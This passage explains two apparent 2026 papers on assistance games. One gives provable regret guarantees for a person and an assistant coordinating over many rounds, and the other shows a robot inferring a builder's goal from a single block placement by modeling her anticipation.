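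A person's actions alone would identify a goal in such a pool slowly. If all 10^400 goals were equally likely, picking one out would take about 1,330 bits. Someone choosing among 16 actions reveals at most 4 bits per action, so identifying her goal would take more than 330 actions. To be useful before then, an assistant has to rely on a prior that already favors plausible buildings, or on actions that help under many of the remaining goals.

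*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) describes *AssistanceZero* as performing well in experiments but lacking a proof that it plays optimally. The paper provides guarantees for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preferences can change every round, but the sequence can't depend on what the players do.

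The baseline is the best pair of fixed strategies in hindsight. With 20 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5^25 such pairs, or about 3 × 10^17. The algorithms avoid searching them all by exploiting diminishing returns. In effect, the assistant offers a menu that pairs each of the person's actions with a response, and adding a pair helps less as the menu grows.

In the long run, the two players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is an open question. Any total shortfall below this level over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how to translate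 sequences of her actions into strategies for the assistant, the total grows no faster than √T, and 100 times as many rounds are enough for the same reduction.

These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, one that rarely changes her strategy so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which a value learner usually does not. The result is therefore more about coordination between the players than about learning a goal from behavior alone.

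Another paper from July 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), identifies games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become shape A or shape B. If the person wants A, the only useful next move is to add a block at the side, but if she wants B, adding one on top is equally useful.

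The baseline is a robot that assumes she ignores its presence and plans as if she were working alone. When she adds a block at the side, this action has probability 1 under A and one half under B. If the robot's prior for A is b, its posterior is

P(A | side) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, the posterior for A is only 0.46, so the robot completes B. If she adds a block on top instead, the robot becomes sure she wants B and completes it. Whenever b is below one third, no move of hers will get her shape A, however rational the robot thinks she is.

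Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that the person anticipates how the baseline robot would interpret her. If she wants B, she will add a block on top, which can't be mistaken for A. A block at the side therefore indicates A, and the robot can complete either shape correctly after one move. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best pair of strategies in any game where each goal leads to its own distinguishable action.

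The robot benefits from this code only if the person uses it. With b = 0.3, the baseline robot always builds B, so it is wrong 30% of the time. The new robot makes no mistakes if she signals as it expects. If she ignores the robot and picks at random between her two useful moves when she wants B, it is wrong 35% of the time. She has to discover which move the robot will interpret correctly, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider the new robot safer because it always leaves her a way to get the shape she wants.
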